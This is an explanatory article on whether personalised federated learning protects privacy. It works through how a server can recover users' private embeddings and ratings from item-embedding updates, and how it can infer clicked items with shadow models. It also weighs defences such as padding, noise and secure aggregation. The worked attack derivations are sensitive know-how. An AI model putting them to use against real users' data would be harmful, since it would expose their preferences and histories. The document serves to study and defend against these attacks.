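# Does personalised federated learning protect privacy? What a server can learn when user embeddings and layers stay on the device

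## What stays on the device, what is sent, and who might look

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data, such as messages, photographs or viewing histories, and sends back the changes, which a central server combines into a better version. Personalised federated learning also keeps part of the model on the device, usually a few layers of a neural network or a vector that describes the user, and sends the server only the changes to the part that everyone shares. Most designers of these systems wanted better predictions for people whose tastes differ. Several also promised privacy, but whether they can deliver it depends on how much the shared part reveals about users.

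### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) named federated learning and described the procedure that most later systems follow. At the start of each round, the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each chosen device then runs gradient descent on its own data. It measures the model's error on its examples, computes which way and how strongly to move each parameter to reduce that error (the gradient), moves the parameters a little, and repeats. It then sends its updated parameters to the server, which averages the parameters from all the chosen devices, counting a device with 200 examples twice as heavily as one with 100. The average becomes the model for the next round.

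In some systems devices return a gradient, and in others they return the changed parameters. The difference matters little to an onlooker, because the server can subtract the parameters it sent out from the ones it gets back. Here, *update* means either one. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, letting devices take many steps between rounds cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which helps because phones upload slowly. It also means that an update often combines many gradients.

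*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the population for training on phones at between a million and ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and training lasting one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once. Most of the research designs below assume a much smaller population, with the same devices taking part repeatedly.

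McMahan and colleagues originally argued that an update carries only what is necessary to improve one model and that the server can discard it after use. Because processing data cannot add information about it, an update also holds at most what the raw data held, and generally far less. But they added that the strength of the privacy benefit "depends on the content of the updates" and that the arrangement still requires "some trust of the server". In a footnote they gave a case where the protection fails. If the model's input is a list of which words a text contains, only words the user typed produce a non-zero gradient, so one update reveals exactly which words the user typed. They thought a sum of many gradients from a dense network would be a harder target, though still open to attack.

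### A recommender cut in two

Recommendation is the clearest case for keeping part of a model on the device. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique, gives each user and each item a short vector of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's and item's vectors position by position and adds up the products. In this invented example, three people have each rated two of three films, and the numbers in brackets are the vectors.

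| | Film A (2, 0) | Film B (0, 2) | Film C (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Ben (1, 2) | ? | 4 | 4 |
| Chloe (1, 1) | 2 | ? | 3 |

Training starts from random user and item vectors and adjusts them until their products match the known ratings, with a small penalty that stops the numbers from growing large. The model can then predict the missing ratings. Ana's predicted rating for Film C is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, so the system should recommend it to her. In matrix notation, R ≈ XᵀY, where R is the table of ratings, X holds the users' vectors and Y holds the items' vectors.

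These vectors are the user embeddings and item embeddings. Film A's embedding is shaped by everybody's ratings, but Ana's is shaped only by her own. *Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method that rebuilds the local part whenever a device needs it. The paper points out that a server holding user embeddings could trivially recover people's preferences. In the example, the server would multiply Ana's embedding, (2, 1), by the item embeddings it already has and get 4, 2 and 5.

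*Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues at Huawei, 2019) leaves the user embeddings on the devices. Collaborative filtering means predicting one person's tastes from other people's. The server sends every device all the item embeddings. The device holds these fixed and uses a single formula to compute the user embedding that best fits its user's history, which takes no information about anyone else. It then computes a gradient for each item embedding, which shows how to change that embedding to fit this user better, and sends the gradients to the server. The server adds up the gradients from all devices, updates the item embeddings and sends out the new ones. In the experiments on real data, the server made ten of these updates each time the devices recomputed their user embeddings, so each device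 computed ten successive sets of gradients from the same user embedding.

They tried this on MovieLens, a public collection of about a million ratings of 3,952 films by 6,040 people. They ignored the star values and treated any film a person had rated as watched. Watched films counted for more in training than the rest, since a missing rating may only mean that the user never heard of the film. Each embedding had only two to four numbers, so the secret on each device was small. Of the ten films the system recommended to each user, 29.93% were correct on average, against 30.08% for the same method with all the data in one place. They concluded that federation gives recommendations of similar quality "while fully preserving the user's privacy".

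They did not test that last phrase in any experiment, and they left attacks to future work. They argued that the server need not know who sent which gradients, because it only adds them up. That is true of the sum, but each device's gradients still arrive separately before the server adds them, and nothing in the method prevents the server's operator from keeping them.

Later recommenders often reduce traffic by sending updates for only some items. If a device sent updates only for the films its user had watched, the list would reveal the user's viewing history, so designers mix in some films the user has not watched. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these additions pseudo-interactions and explains that too many make the recommendations worse and congest the network, while too few expose what the user likes.

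### Splitting a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. The early layers, called the encoder, turn the raw input into a compact description, and the last layers, called the head, turn that description into an answer. A device could keep a whole personal network, but that takes memory, and a large network that trains further on one person's few examples tends to forget its original task. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* gives both as reasons to personalise only some components, though designers have disagreed about which ones to choose.

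*Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* (Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) kept the head local and shared the encoder because users can disagree. Two people may rate the beauty of the same photograph differently, and one common model cannot return two answers to one input. In the paper's method, FedPer, each device trains both parts together, sends back only the shared layers, and keeps its head between rounds. The experiments included Flickr photographs rated from 1 to 5, with 30 of the raters as the devices. Under ordinary federated learning, one of the two networks tested did about as well as random guessing, while its FedPer version learned individual tastes.

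In FedPer, the part of the model that stays on the device can be as small as one layer. Arivazhagan and colleagues varied it from the final layer alone to the final layer plus three blocks, and found no clear effect on accuracy as long as at least one layer was local. A device might therefore keep one layer and send updates for all 16 blocks of the larger network. Every device also took part in all 100 rounds, which would have given a curious server 100 updates from each user. Arivazhagan and colleagues made no new privacy claims, listing leakage as a separate challenge and limiting their contribution to uneven data. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), a survey of methods for such data, describes reduced traffic as a second benefit, with the drawback that each device must store its own layers permanently.

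In *Think Locally, Act Globally*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020) use the reverse split. Their method, LG-FedAvg, keeps the encoder on the device and shares the head, which can be small because it only has to process compact descriptions. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each device pictures from just two classes. On pictures from a device's own classes, LG-FedAvg was 91.07% accurate, against 58.99% for ordinary federated averaging, and the devices sent 8.5 billion parameters in total instead of 12.7 billion.

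The LG-FedAvg run consisted of 1,200 rounds of ordinary federated averaging, in which devices send the whole network, and only 100 rounds of the split method. All the devices also sent their encoders to the server once, to be averaged for making predictions for a new device. The privacy of a split design therefore depends partly on whether the local part stayed on the device from the first round.

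Liang and colleagues wrote that local encoders can learn descriptions that "obfuscate protected attributes such as race, age, and gender". To test this for race and gender, they trained a model to predict from census-style records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, while a second network, the adversary, tried to guess the two traits. The adversary scored 65.5 against ordinary federated averaging and 63.3 against the split model, where 50 is chance, and the gap was within the noise of the runs. Its score dropped to 50.1 only when they trained the encoder specifically to defeat it, which lowered accuracy on income by about two points. The extra training therefore provided nearly all of the protection. The adversary also saw the encoder's descriptions, whereas a server would see updates to the head. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues conceded that updates "could possibly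 reveal sensitive information" to the server or a third party.

A third design puts the user embedding back, this time as an extra input to a neural network. *Federated User Representation Learning*, or FURL (Bui, Malik and colleagues, 2019), describes a network that turns a message into a vector, attaches the user's embedding and passes both through the final layers. Everything except the embedding is shared. One task was to predict which of 256 Reddit forums a user had posted a comment in. The federated model's accuracy was 11.90% without user embeddings and 62.41% with them, close to the 66.13% that the same model reached with all the data on one server.

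Bui and colleagues explained that the embedding is sensitive because only that user's data shape it. Their plots support this, since people who posted mostly in the same forum, about politics or basketball for instance, had embeddings close together. Storing embeddings locally, they wrote, "not only preserves user privacy" but also makes better use of memory.

The FURL paper also gives conditions under which training produces identical results whether the embeddings stay on the devices or go to the server, and most common personalisation techniques meet them. Under these conditions, keeping the embeddings on the devices doesn't reduce accuracy. But it also doesn't change the updates to the shared layers, so the server still receives everything except the embeddings.

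Silva, Metcalf and colleagues (2022) were more cautious in *FedEmbed*. Devices add random noise to the gradients they share, because the researchers accepted an earlier finding that splitting a network between device and server hides a user's identity but "does not guarantee privacy". They reasoned that the personal embedding needs no noise because it is never sent to the server. The device attaches the embedding to the input and the middle layers, and also uses it to place the user in a group of like-minded people who share a head. They chose shared heads because a private head for each user would have too little data to work well after the noise is added.

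In FedEmbed, the noise can also hide which group a user belongs to. A device computes zero gradients for the heads of all other groups, so without noise, a server able to read one device's update could identify the user's group from the head with non-zero values. The local embedding picks the group, so the shared update would also reveal something about that embedding. The noise was optional, and Silva and colleagues ran their experiments both with and without it.

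### Who might look, and for what

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack and what the attacker can see and do. In federated learning, the most obvious potential attacker is whoever runs the server. A *passive server*, which many papers call "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest", follows the protocol but analyses what it receives. *VFEFL* (2025), a cryptographic design for federated learning, assumes a passive server that may also try gradient inversion, searching for the data whose simulated update best matches the real one. An *active server* alters the model or the items it sends so that it can learn more from the replies. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) covers both kinds, as well as a server that colludes with some participants.

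The other participants are also observers, because each of them receives every new version of the shared part. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) treats the server as fully trusted and the participants as the threat. These participants do their assigned work, then use a generative network, which learns to produce imitations of data, to reconstruct what others hold. A system can therefore meet its own privacy goal and still leave data exposed to someone its designers chose to trust.

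The grid below sets the three observers against four things they might want to know, with the route each would try.

| Target | Passive server | Active server | Other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local part itself, such as a user embedding or private layers | Calculate it from a device's updates | Send parameters chosen so that the reply depends on it more plainly | Work backwards from the averaged shared part |
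| Interactions: which items the user rated, clicked or liked | See which item embeddings a device moved, and how | Plant altered items and study the reply | See which item embeddings moved between rounds |
| Attributes: traits such as gender or age that the model does not predict | Train a classifier on updates from people with known traits | Shape the shared part so that the trait affects the update more | Train a classifier on changes in the average |
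| Membership: whether a record or person took part in training | Check whether the record would produce such an update | Alter parameters so that the record leaves a larger trace | Check how well the shared part fits the record |

Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when all the participants are patients of one clinic. Another client, shown in the right-hand column, is generally in the weakest position to learn about a user, because it sees only an average over everyone in the round. Without added protection, the server receives each device's update separately.

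*Differential privacy* is one of three kinds of protection that recur in this field. It is a mathematical guarantee that changing one record, or all of one person's data, changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller privacy budget, ε (epsilon), gives a stronger guarantee. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Systems obtain the guarantee by capping the influence of each contribution and adding random noise. Under *local differential privacy*, each device adds the noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the server.

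*Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of many updates. In a simple version, pairs of devices agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. *FastSecAgg* (2020) defines the goal as ensuring that a server and a limited number of colluding devices learn nothing about anyone else's update beyond what the sum implies. If the server colludes with all the devices but one, it can subtract their updates from the sum and read the last one. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* notes that this limit applies to every scheme of this type. *Homomorphic encryption* allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server can add up updates that it cannot read, as long as someone else holds the key.

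None of the four neural-network designs has secure aggregation or encryption built in, and only FedEmbed comes with noise. The split hides the local part from direct view, but updates to the shared part may still reveal something about it, because the device uses the local part to compute them. Ana's phone, for example, needs her embedding to work out how the embedding of Film C should change. Descriptions of the field can nevertheless make added protections look unnecessary. Mi and colleagues write that the server in a federated recommender collects only "privacy-free parameters". *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", though it also catalogues attacks on updates.

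## The algebra: why an update to an item reveals the user's private vector

In a recommender built on matrix factorisation, a server can use school algebra to extract a user's private data from the updates to the shared item embeddings. Let u be the user embedding, vⱼ the embedding of item j, and rⱼ the user's rating of that item. The model predicts this rating as the dot product u·vⱼ, so its error is eⱼ = rⱼ − u·vⱼ.

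Training reduces the squared error eⱼ². Its gradient with respect to vⱼ is −2eⱼu, so the update to the item embedding is a multiple of eⱼu. Because eⱼ is a single number, it can only scale u or reverse its direction, so all the item updates from one user lie along the line through u. Below, the step size absorbs the factor of 2, and the device uploads eⱼu for each item.

Regularisation, the usual penalty on large embeddings, changes the upload to eⱼu − λvⱼ, where λ is a small constant. The uploads are no longer parallel to one another, but the server sent out vⱼ and normally sets λ, so it can add λvⱼ to each upload to recover eⱼu.

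Jiang, Li and Lin (2017) noticed this while designing a recommender of the same split kind in *Towards a More Reliable Privacy-preserving Recommender System*. They described u as the "greatest common divisor" of the uploads and expected a server to approximate it within a few rounds once u had settled. The comparison works for the direction of u but not for its length, because the errors are not whole numbers and a single round of uploads is consistent with many lengths. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. For a user with n rated items and an embedding of d numbers, the server has n + d unknowns. The uploads contain n × d numbers, but every row is a multiple of the same vector, so only n + d − 1 of them are independent, which leaves the length of u undetermined.

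### Finding the missing number

An invented user, Dina, has the private vector u = (1, 2). She gave 4 stars to a film with the embedding (1, 0) and 3 stars to one with the embedding (0, 1). The model predicts 1 for the first film and 2 for the second, so the errors are 3 and 1, and her phone uploads (3, 6) and (1, 2).

Both uploads point along (1, 2), so Dina's vector must be s × (1, 2) for some number s. For a given s, the errors are 3/s and 1/s, and adding the predictions back gives ratings of 3/s + s for the first film and 1/s + 2s for the second. With s = 3, for example, the ratings would be 4 and 6⅓. If the service accepts only whole stars from 1 to 5, only s = 1 works, and the server learns Dina's vector and both her ratings after one round.

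That depends on the rating scale. Some versions of MovieLens allow half stars, and s = 2 also works on that scale. Dina could then have the vector (2, 4) and ratings of 3.5 and 4.5, which would reverse her order of preference. A third rated film would usually determine s, since the same value has to fit all three ratings.

The server can find the scale of Dina's vector from a second round, without any assumption about stars. Dina's phone also updates her own vector, adding the step size times the sum of eⱼvⱼ. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.1 × (3, 1), and her vector becomes (1.3, 2.1). All her uploads in the next round point along this new vector, whatever the item embeddings are by then. If she had started at (2, 4) and sent the same first-round uploads, the errors would have been 1.5 and 0.5, and her new vector would have been (2.15, 4.05), which points in a different direction. In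 general, if she started at (s, 2s), her new vector would be (s + 0.3/s, 2s + 0.1/s). Its entries must be in the ratio 1.3 to 2.1, which gives s² = 1. The server can discard s = −1 because it makes both ratings negative.

### Two rounds in general

*Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) generalised this, showing that two consecutive uploads from a user are enough to recover that user's ratings. The printed equations omit parts that the argument needs, including the factor of −2 and the regularisation term in the item gradient, and the step size in the rule for updating u. The conclusion holds once these are restored.

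Let d be any vector along the line of the first round's uploads. Then u = s d for an unknown s. Each upload equals cⱼd for a number cⱼ that the server can read off, so eⱼ = cⱼ/s. Let w be the sum of cⱼvⱼ over the rated items, which the server can also compute. If γ is the step size, the device moves its user embedding to

u′ = s d + (γ/s) w.

The second round's uploads supply a vector d′ that points the same way as u′. Comparing the first two entries of each vector gives

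s² = γ (w₂d′₁ − w₁d′₂) / (d₁d′₂ − d₂d′₁),

and the ratings follow as rⱼ = cⱼ/s + s (d·vⱼ). For Dina, d = (1, 2), w = (3, 1) and d′ = (1.3, 2.1), so both the top and the bottom of the fraction come to −0.5, and s² = 1.

The formula fails if u′ is parallel to u, because the denominator is then zero. Chai and colleagues used a different approach that also works in most of those cases. A rating does not change between rounds, so the two rounds' expressions for rⱼ must be equal. Substitution leaves one equation in one entry of u, which they proposed solving numerically with Newton's method. Multiplying it out gives a quadratic in the square of that entry, so there are at most two candidates, and a second rated item will normally rule out the wrong one.

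Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*, gave a version with regularisation. They listed the two uploads and the rule for updating u, and noted that the server lacks only the two successive user embeddings and the ratings. Regularisation shrinks u slightly at every step, by a factor the server can calculate and divide out. One sign in the paper contradicts an earlier equation, and the devices update u before computing the item updates. Correcting the sign and allowing for that order changes the formula, but s² is still its only unknown.

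Hua, Xia and Zhong had recognised the danger of comparing rounds by 2015. *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* proposed keeping user embeddings away from an untrusted recommender and having devices add noise to what they send. If a device reuses the same noise every round, the server can cancel it by subtracting one upload from the next. The paper calls this the difference attack, and its remedy includes extra noise that each device draws afresh every round.

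### Which items the user rated, and padding

Even without algebra, the server can tell which items a user rated, because an unrated item has no error and therefore a zero update. Jiang and colleagues called this existence leakage. Mi and colleagues note that the size of an update depends on whether the rating was high or low, so the sizes also reveal something about the ratings.

Encrypting the updates does not hide which items a user rated if the device sends updates only for those items. *Efficient Federated Matrix Factorization Against Inference Attacks* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two versions of an encrypted recommender. In one, devices upload updates only for rated items, which is fast but reveals the list to the server. In the other, they also upload an encrypted zero for every unrated item. The server cannot distinguish these zeros from real updates, but the extra encryption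 makes training much slower.

Most designers who leave the updates readable pad the list with some unrated items. Jiang and colleagues showed why drawing new padding in every round fails. If a device sends each rated item with probability 0.6 and each unrated item with probability 0.1, then after a hundred rounds the server can tell rated items from unrated ones by how often each appeared. In their design, each device therefore builds one false list at the start, with some rated items missing and some unrated ones added, and draws from that list in every round, so averaging over many rounds can recover only the false list.

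FedRec, a later method, works with ratings and has to fill in the missing ones. Each device picks one to three unrated items for every rated one and gives them virtual ratings (Liang, Pan and Ming, 2021, *FedRec++*). Early in training the virtual rating is the user's own average, and later it is the model's prediction. On the MovieLens set of a million ratings, predictions were off by an average of 0.7193 stars without the unrated items and 0.7263 with three for every rated item, so adding them reduced accuracy only slightly.

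*FedRecAttack* (2022), a paper about sabotaging recommenders, stated that such padding lets a server learn only that an item is either real or a decoy. This is too optimistic for a dot-product model with explicit ratings when devices upload plain gradients, as they do in that paper. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) points out that padding leaves the gradients of the rated items unchanged, so a server can still infer those ratings. The server can also use the gradients to identify the decoys. Suppose Dina's phone adds a third film as a decoy, with the embedding (1, 1), and gives it her average rating of 3.5. The model predicts 3, the error is 0.5, and the phone uploads (0.5, 1).

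| Film | Embedding | Upload | Rating the server works out with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First film, which Dina rated 4 | (1, 0) | (3, 6) | 4 |
| Second film, which Dina rated 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Decoy | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 3.5 |

Nobody can give 3.5 on a whole-star scale, so the third film must be a decoy. Padding interferes with the two-round formula, because w should include only the rated films. But if a user has rated dozens of films, the server can instead look for the value of s that turns many of the ratings into whole numbers at once. The decoy also points along (1, 2), like the real uploads, so it gives the server another copy of Dina's direction. The server would immediately spot a decoy that pointed in any other direction.

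Other designs choose their decoys differently. In *Federated Social Recommendation with Graph Neural Network* (2021), the device predicts a score for each decoy and rounds it to get the label. Rounding removes the fractions that would identify a decoy, but a rounded label is never more than half a star from the prediction. In a dot-product model without noise, any larger error, such as Dina's 3 on the first film, would have to come from a real rating. *FedGNN* (2021) gives the decoys' updates the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and relies on having many more decoys than real items. It also encrypts the item identities and adds noise to the updates. Jiang and colleagues drew their decoys' errors at random from the user's real errors and also added noise. Without the noise, most of their decoys could be identified by their fractional ratings, as Dina's can.

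FedRec++ tries to recover the lost accuracy by having each device also send its decoy updates to another user's device, called a helper. The helpers add up the decoys and report the total, which the server subtracts. With three decoys for every real item, the average error fell back to 0.7196. Liang, Pan and Ming argue that even a server colluding with the helpers would learn nothing about who rated what, because the helpers do not know who sent which update. But the helper and the server receive identical copies of each decoy, so together they could match the copies and tell which of a user's updates are fake.

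### When the observer is another participant

Gao, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization*, asked what two participants, A and B, could learn about each other, and sorted the possible arrangements by what each one holds. Both participants are passive observers, and they could be two companies that pool their recommenders.

| Gao and colleagues' name | Arrangement | What leaks | Their verdict on resilience |
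|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Both hold ratings for the same users and items, and both hold the whole model | Ratings and user identities | Weak |
| Vertical | A holds the ratings, and B supplies other facts about the same users | A receives B's summary of those facts and sends nothing back; matching up the users exposes identities to both | Strong for A, weak for B |
| Federated transfer | Different users, same items; item embeddings are common to both, and user embeddings stay local | Ratings and user embeddings, but not identities | Medium |

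The split recommender is the federated transfer arrangement, though Chai and colleagues call it horizontal, so the labels differ between papers. A knows its own item embeddings and the average, so it can subtract to get B's update. Gao and colleagues assume that only one of B's users has rated a given item in that round, which is reasonable when ratings are sparse, and that this user's embedding has almost stopped changing. One item is then enough to find the length s of u. If c and c′ are the multiples of d in two successive uploads, and v and v′ are the item's embeddings at those times, then s² = (c − c′) / (d·(v′ − v)).

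The "medium" verdict depends on B's users remaining anonymous to A. It is less reassuring when a server receives updates directly from people's phones, because the server will often know whose phone sent them. The subtraction also needs a small group. With a thousand participants, A could subtract its own update but would be left with the sum of the other 999. Gao and colleagues argued all this theoretically and left experiments for later.

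### What the derivation assumes

The recovery is exact only if the server sees each user's update separately and without noise, the device takes a single gradient step from the item embeddings it received, the ratings are explicit, and the prediction is a plain dot product. Under secure aggregation, the update for each item combines many users' vectors, and the updates for different items are no longer parallel.

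Taking several local steps before reporting makes a user's vector harder to recover, but doesn't hide it. If Dina's phone takes two steps, changing both her vector and its own copy of the item embeddings, the two films' embeddings move along roughly (1, 1.88). That direction lies between her starting vector, (1, 2), and her vector after one step, which points along (1, 1.62). With more films, each update is a slightly different blend of the vectors her phone used during training. The server can no longer solve a simple equation for her vector, but it can use gradient inversion to search for her vector and ratings. *NL-SME* (2025), a method for reconstructing images from multi-step updates, shows that such a search can approximate the accumulated gradient with two gradient calculations per search step, instead of replaying all of the local training.

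Large batches protect users less here than in image models, where many photographs change the same weights and their effects mix. A user rates each film once, and each film has its own embedding, so thirty ratings produce thirty separate updates. Updates mix only when one participant, such as a company, holds many users' data. Even in neural networks, large batches don't reliably prevent attacks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attacks now extend to large batches and to leakage that builds up over many rounds.

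Many services record only what people watched or clicked. Chai and colleagues named Ammad-ud-din and colleagues' recommender as the target of their proof, but that system learns from viewing and uses different formulas. *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering with Implicit Feedback* (Minto, Haller and colleagues, 2021) gives these formulas before adding its own noise. Each item has a target of 1 if the user watched it and 0 if not, so every item gets an update, and the list of non-zero updates no longer shows what the user watched. But the updates are still multiples of u, and the length of u is easier to find. An unwatched film contributes −(u·vⱼ)u, which equals −s²(d·vⱼ)d, so the server can calculate a value of s² from each film by dividing −cⱼ by d·vⱼ. Most people have watched only a small part of the catalogue, so most films will give the same value, and the films that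 give a different one are those the user watched. This takes only one round and doesn't rely on ratings being whole stars.

When a neural network combines the user and item embeddings, the update to an item embedding no longer points along u. It depends on the network's weights and on how the error flows back through them, and attacks on neural recommenders generally work by search or by statistical comparison. If the network's weights are shared, though, the server can recover u from their gradients. Suppose that the first layer multiplies u by a row of weights and adds a constant, the bias. In a single training step, the gradient for that row is some number times u, and the gradient for the bias is that same number. This holds for a batch of any size, because u is the same for every item or message in it. A server that receives (0.4, 0.8) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias can divide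 to get u = (1, 2), which gives its length as well as its direction. FURL, the network that takes a user embedding as an extra input, has the same structure.

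## Experiments: recovering what a user clicked when the server only watches

The server could recover Dina's ratings because her phone sent exact multiples of her vector and because star ratings are whole numbers. An attacker has neither advantage against many recommenders, which learn from clicks, views or purchases and pass the user and item embeddings through a neural network instead of multiplying them together. The attacker then has to guess what the user clicked, simulate training on that guess, and compare the result with what the device sent.

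### Real items and sampled ones

A model trained only on clicks could predict a click every time and never be wrong, so each device also trains on *negative samples*, items its user never clicked. Clicked items get the label 1 and negative samples get 0. Training changes the embeddings of both, so the server sees a list of changed items that mixes the two. With four negative samples for each clicked item, a common choice, only one in five items on the list was clicked.

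Without padding, the list reveals the user's history, as it does with ratings. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that stores items as binary codes. It has this weakness because each device adjusts only the items its user has interacted with. Each device therefore cuts its update into random fragments and swaps most of them with other users' devices before uploading. In systems that use negative samples, the samples are mainly there to improve accuracy, but they also pad the list.

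### Guessing the labels and checking the guesses

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the items a user had clicked from the padding in two recommenders. In Fed-NCF, the device joins the user embedding and an item embedding end to end, 64 numbers each, and a small neural network turns them into the probability of a click. Fed-LightGCN predicts clicks the same way, but first blends the user's embedding with those of the items the user clicked. In both, the user embedding stays on the device. The attacker is a passive server that knows the learning rate and the ratio of negative samples, which it chose.

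The attack rests on an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained three copies of a user's local model, all starting with the same item embeddings. They trained the first copy on the user's real data. They trained the second on the same data but started it from a different user embedding. The third also had a different user embedding, and they flipped the label of one item in its data. After training, that item's embedding in the first copy was usually closer to its embedding in the second copy, which had the correct label, than to its embedding in the third.

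An attacker who knew all the other labels could therefore find the missing one by training with each possible label and checking which result came closer to the user's. For Fed-NCF this gave the right label 93.9% of the time on MovieLens films, 97.6% on games from the Steam store and 99.9% on phone products from Amazon. For Fed-LightGCN the figures were 79.7%, 90.5% and 91.15%. The attacker did not need the user's real embedding, since an arbitrary one worked nearly as well.

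The structure of Fed-NCF probably explains this. A much simpler network might score an item as p·u + q·v, where u is the user embedding, v is the item embedding, and p and q are weights that the server knows. Training would move v along q to raise the score when the label is 1, and the opposite way when it is 0. The user embedding would affect how far v moves but not in which direction, so the server could read off the label without knowing u. In a dot-product model, v moves along u, so a shadow model with the wrong u would move it in a different direction. The extra layers in Fed-NCF give the user embedding some influence over the direction, and the blending in Fed-LightGCN probably gives it more.

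A real server doesn't know the other labels, so Yuan and colleagues had it start from random ones:

1. The server compares the uploaded item embeddings with those it sent out, and lists the items that changed.
2. It labels the listed items at random, marking as many clicked as the sampling ratio implies.
3. It trains its own copy of the recommender, called a *shadow model*, on these invented labels, with an arbitrary user embedding.
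4. It measures how far each item's embedding in the shadow model is from the one the device sent, and accepts the labels of the closest 20% of items.
5. It keeps those labels, relabels the remaining items at random and trains again. It stops when it has accepted as many clicked items as the ratio implies.

If one item in five is real and the server randomly marks one in five as clicked, about 68% of its labels will be right on average, and at least 60% will be right even in the worst case. The shadow model therefore starts with training data much like the user's. But most of the correct labels are zeros (not clicked), so a server that accepts too many labels in the first pass will learn mainly which items are padding and will also keep wrong labels.

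### What the server recovered

Yuan and colleagues counted every recorded rating, game or purchase as a click. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that the user had clicked with the share of clicked items that the server flagged. The server flags about as many items as the user clicked, so the two shares are nearly equal, and an F1 of 0.59 means that about 59% of the flagged items were clicked. The baselines were random guessing and a simple clustering method, which splits the items into two groups by their embeddings and takes the tighter group as the clicked items.

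| F1 score | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Amazon Cell Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fed-NCF, clustering | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fed-NCF, shadow-model attack | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fed-LightGCN, clustering | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Fed-LightGCN, shadow-model attack | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The attack scored roughly three times as high as random guessing on Fed-NCF and nearly twice as high or better on Fed-LightGCN. Each device had made 20 passes over its data before uploading, with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each number in the gradient separately. Either the repeated passes or Adam would break the exact algebra that recovered Dina's vector, but neither stopped a server that could imitate this training.

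The attack can do better than these scores. When the server accepted only the closest 10% of labels in each pass, its F1 for Fed-NCF on MovieLens rose to nearly 0.8, though it needed more passes. When it accepted 90%, F1 fell below 0.3. Knowing which tenth of the items were most popular also helped in most cases, because the server could start by guessing that the user had clicked those.

The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90% accuracy for the attack. That figure comes from the preliminary experiment, in which the attacker already knew every other label. The F1 scores in the table better indicate what a server could do.

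When Yuan and colleagues sorted the MovieLens users into 20 groups by how many films they had rated, the attack did better on the groups with fewer ratings. They used this pattern to explain why the attack did worse on MovieLens, where the average user has 106 interactions, than on Steam, with 31, or Amazon, with 8. But the Amazon scores are no higher than the Steam scores, and for Fed-LightGCN they are much lower, so the number of interactions can't be the whole explanation.

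The attack uses only one upload from each user. In Yuan and colleagues' pseudocode, each device draws new negative samples every time it trains. Jiang and colleagues' objection to fresh padding therefore applies, because the real items appear in every upload and each negative sample appears in only some. The device of an average MovieLens user would add about 424 of the 1,576 films the user hasn't rated, so a given unrated film would appear in 27% of uploads, and only about two unrated films would appear in all of five uploads. For an average Steam user, only about three unplayed games would appear in both of two uploads. A server that received a few uploads from the same user could therefore look for the items that kept appearing, without using shadow models. It would need shadow models mainly in very large systems, where a given phone may take part only once.

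### Does the noise carry a guarantee?

Yuan and colleagues next tested a defence they called local differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to its item embeddings before uploading them. The noise scale is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the embeddings. They measured how much the noise harmed recommendations using Hit@10, the share of users for whom an item held back from training appeared in the top ten suggestions.

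| Noise scale, Fed-NCF on MovieLens | Attacker's F1 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Adding enough noise to bring the attacker close to random guessing eliminated more than half of the successful recommendations. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise is not worth the loss. He and colleagues repeat that conclusion in their survey, reporting that the noise reduced the attack's effectiveness by up to 67% and recommendation accuracy by 65%.

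The conclusion holds much better for Fed-NCF than for Fed-LightGCN. On Steam, noise of 0.01 lowered the attacker's F1 against Fed-LightGCN from 0.60 to 0.34, while Hit@10 fell only from 0.694 to 0.689. Noise of 0.1 lowered F1 to 0.22 but also reduced Hit@10 by about a quarter. On Amazon, noise of 0.01 lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.26 and Hit@10 only from 0.180 to 0.172.

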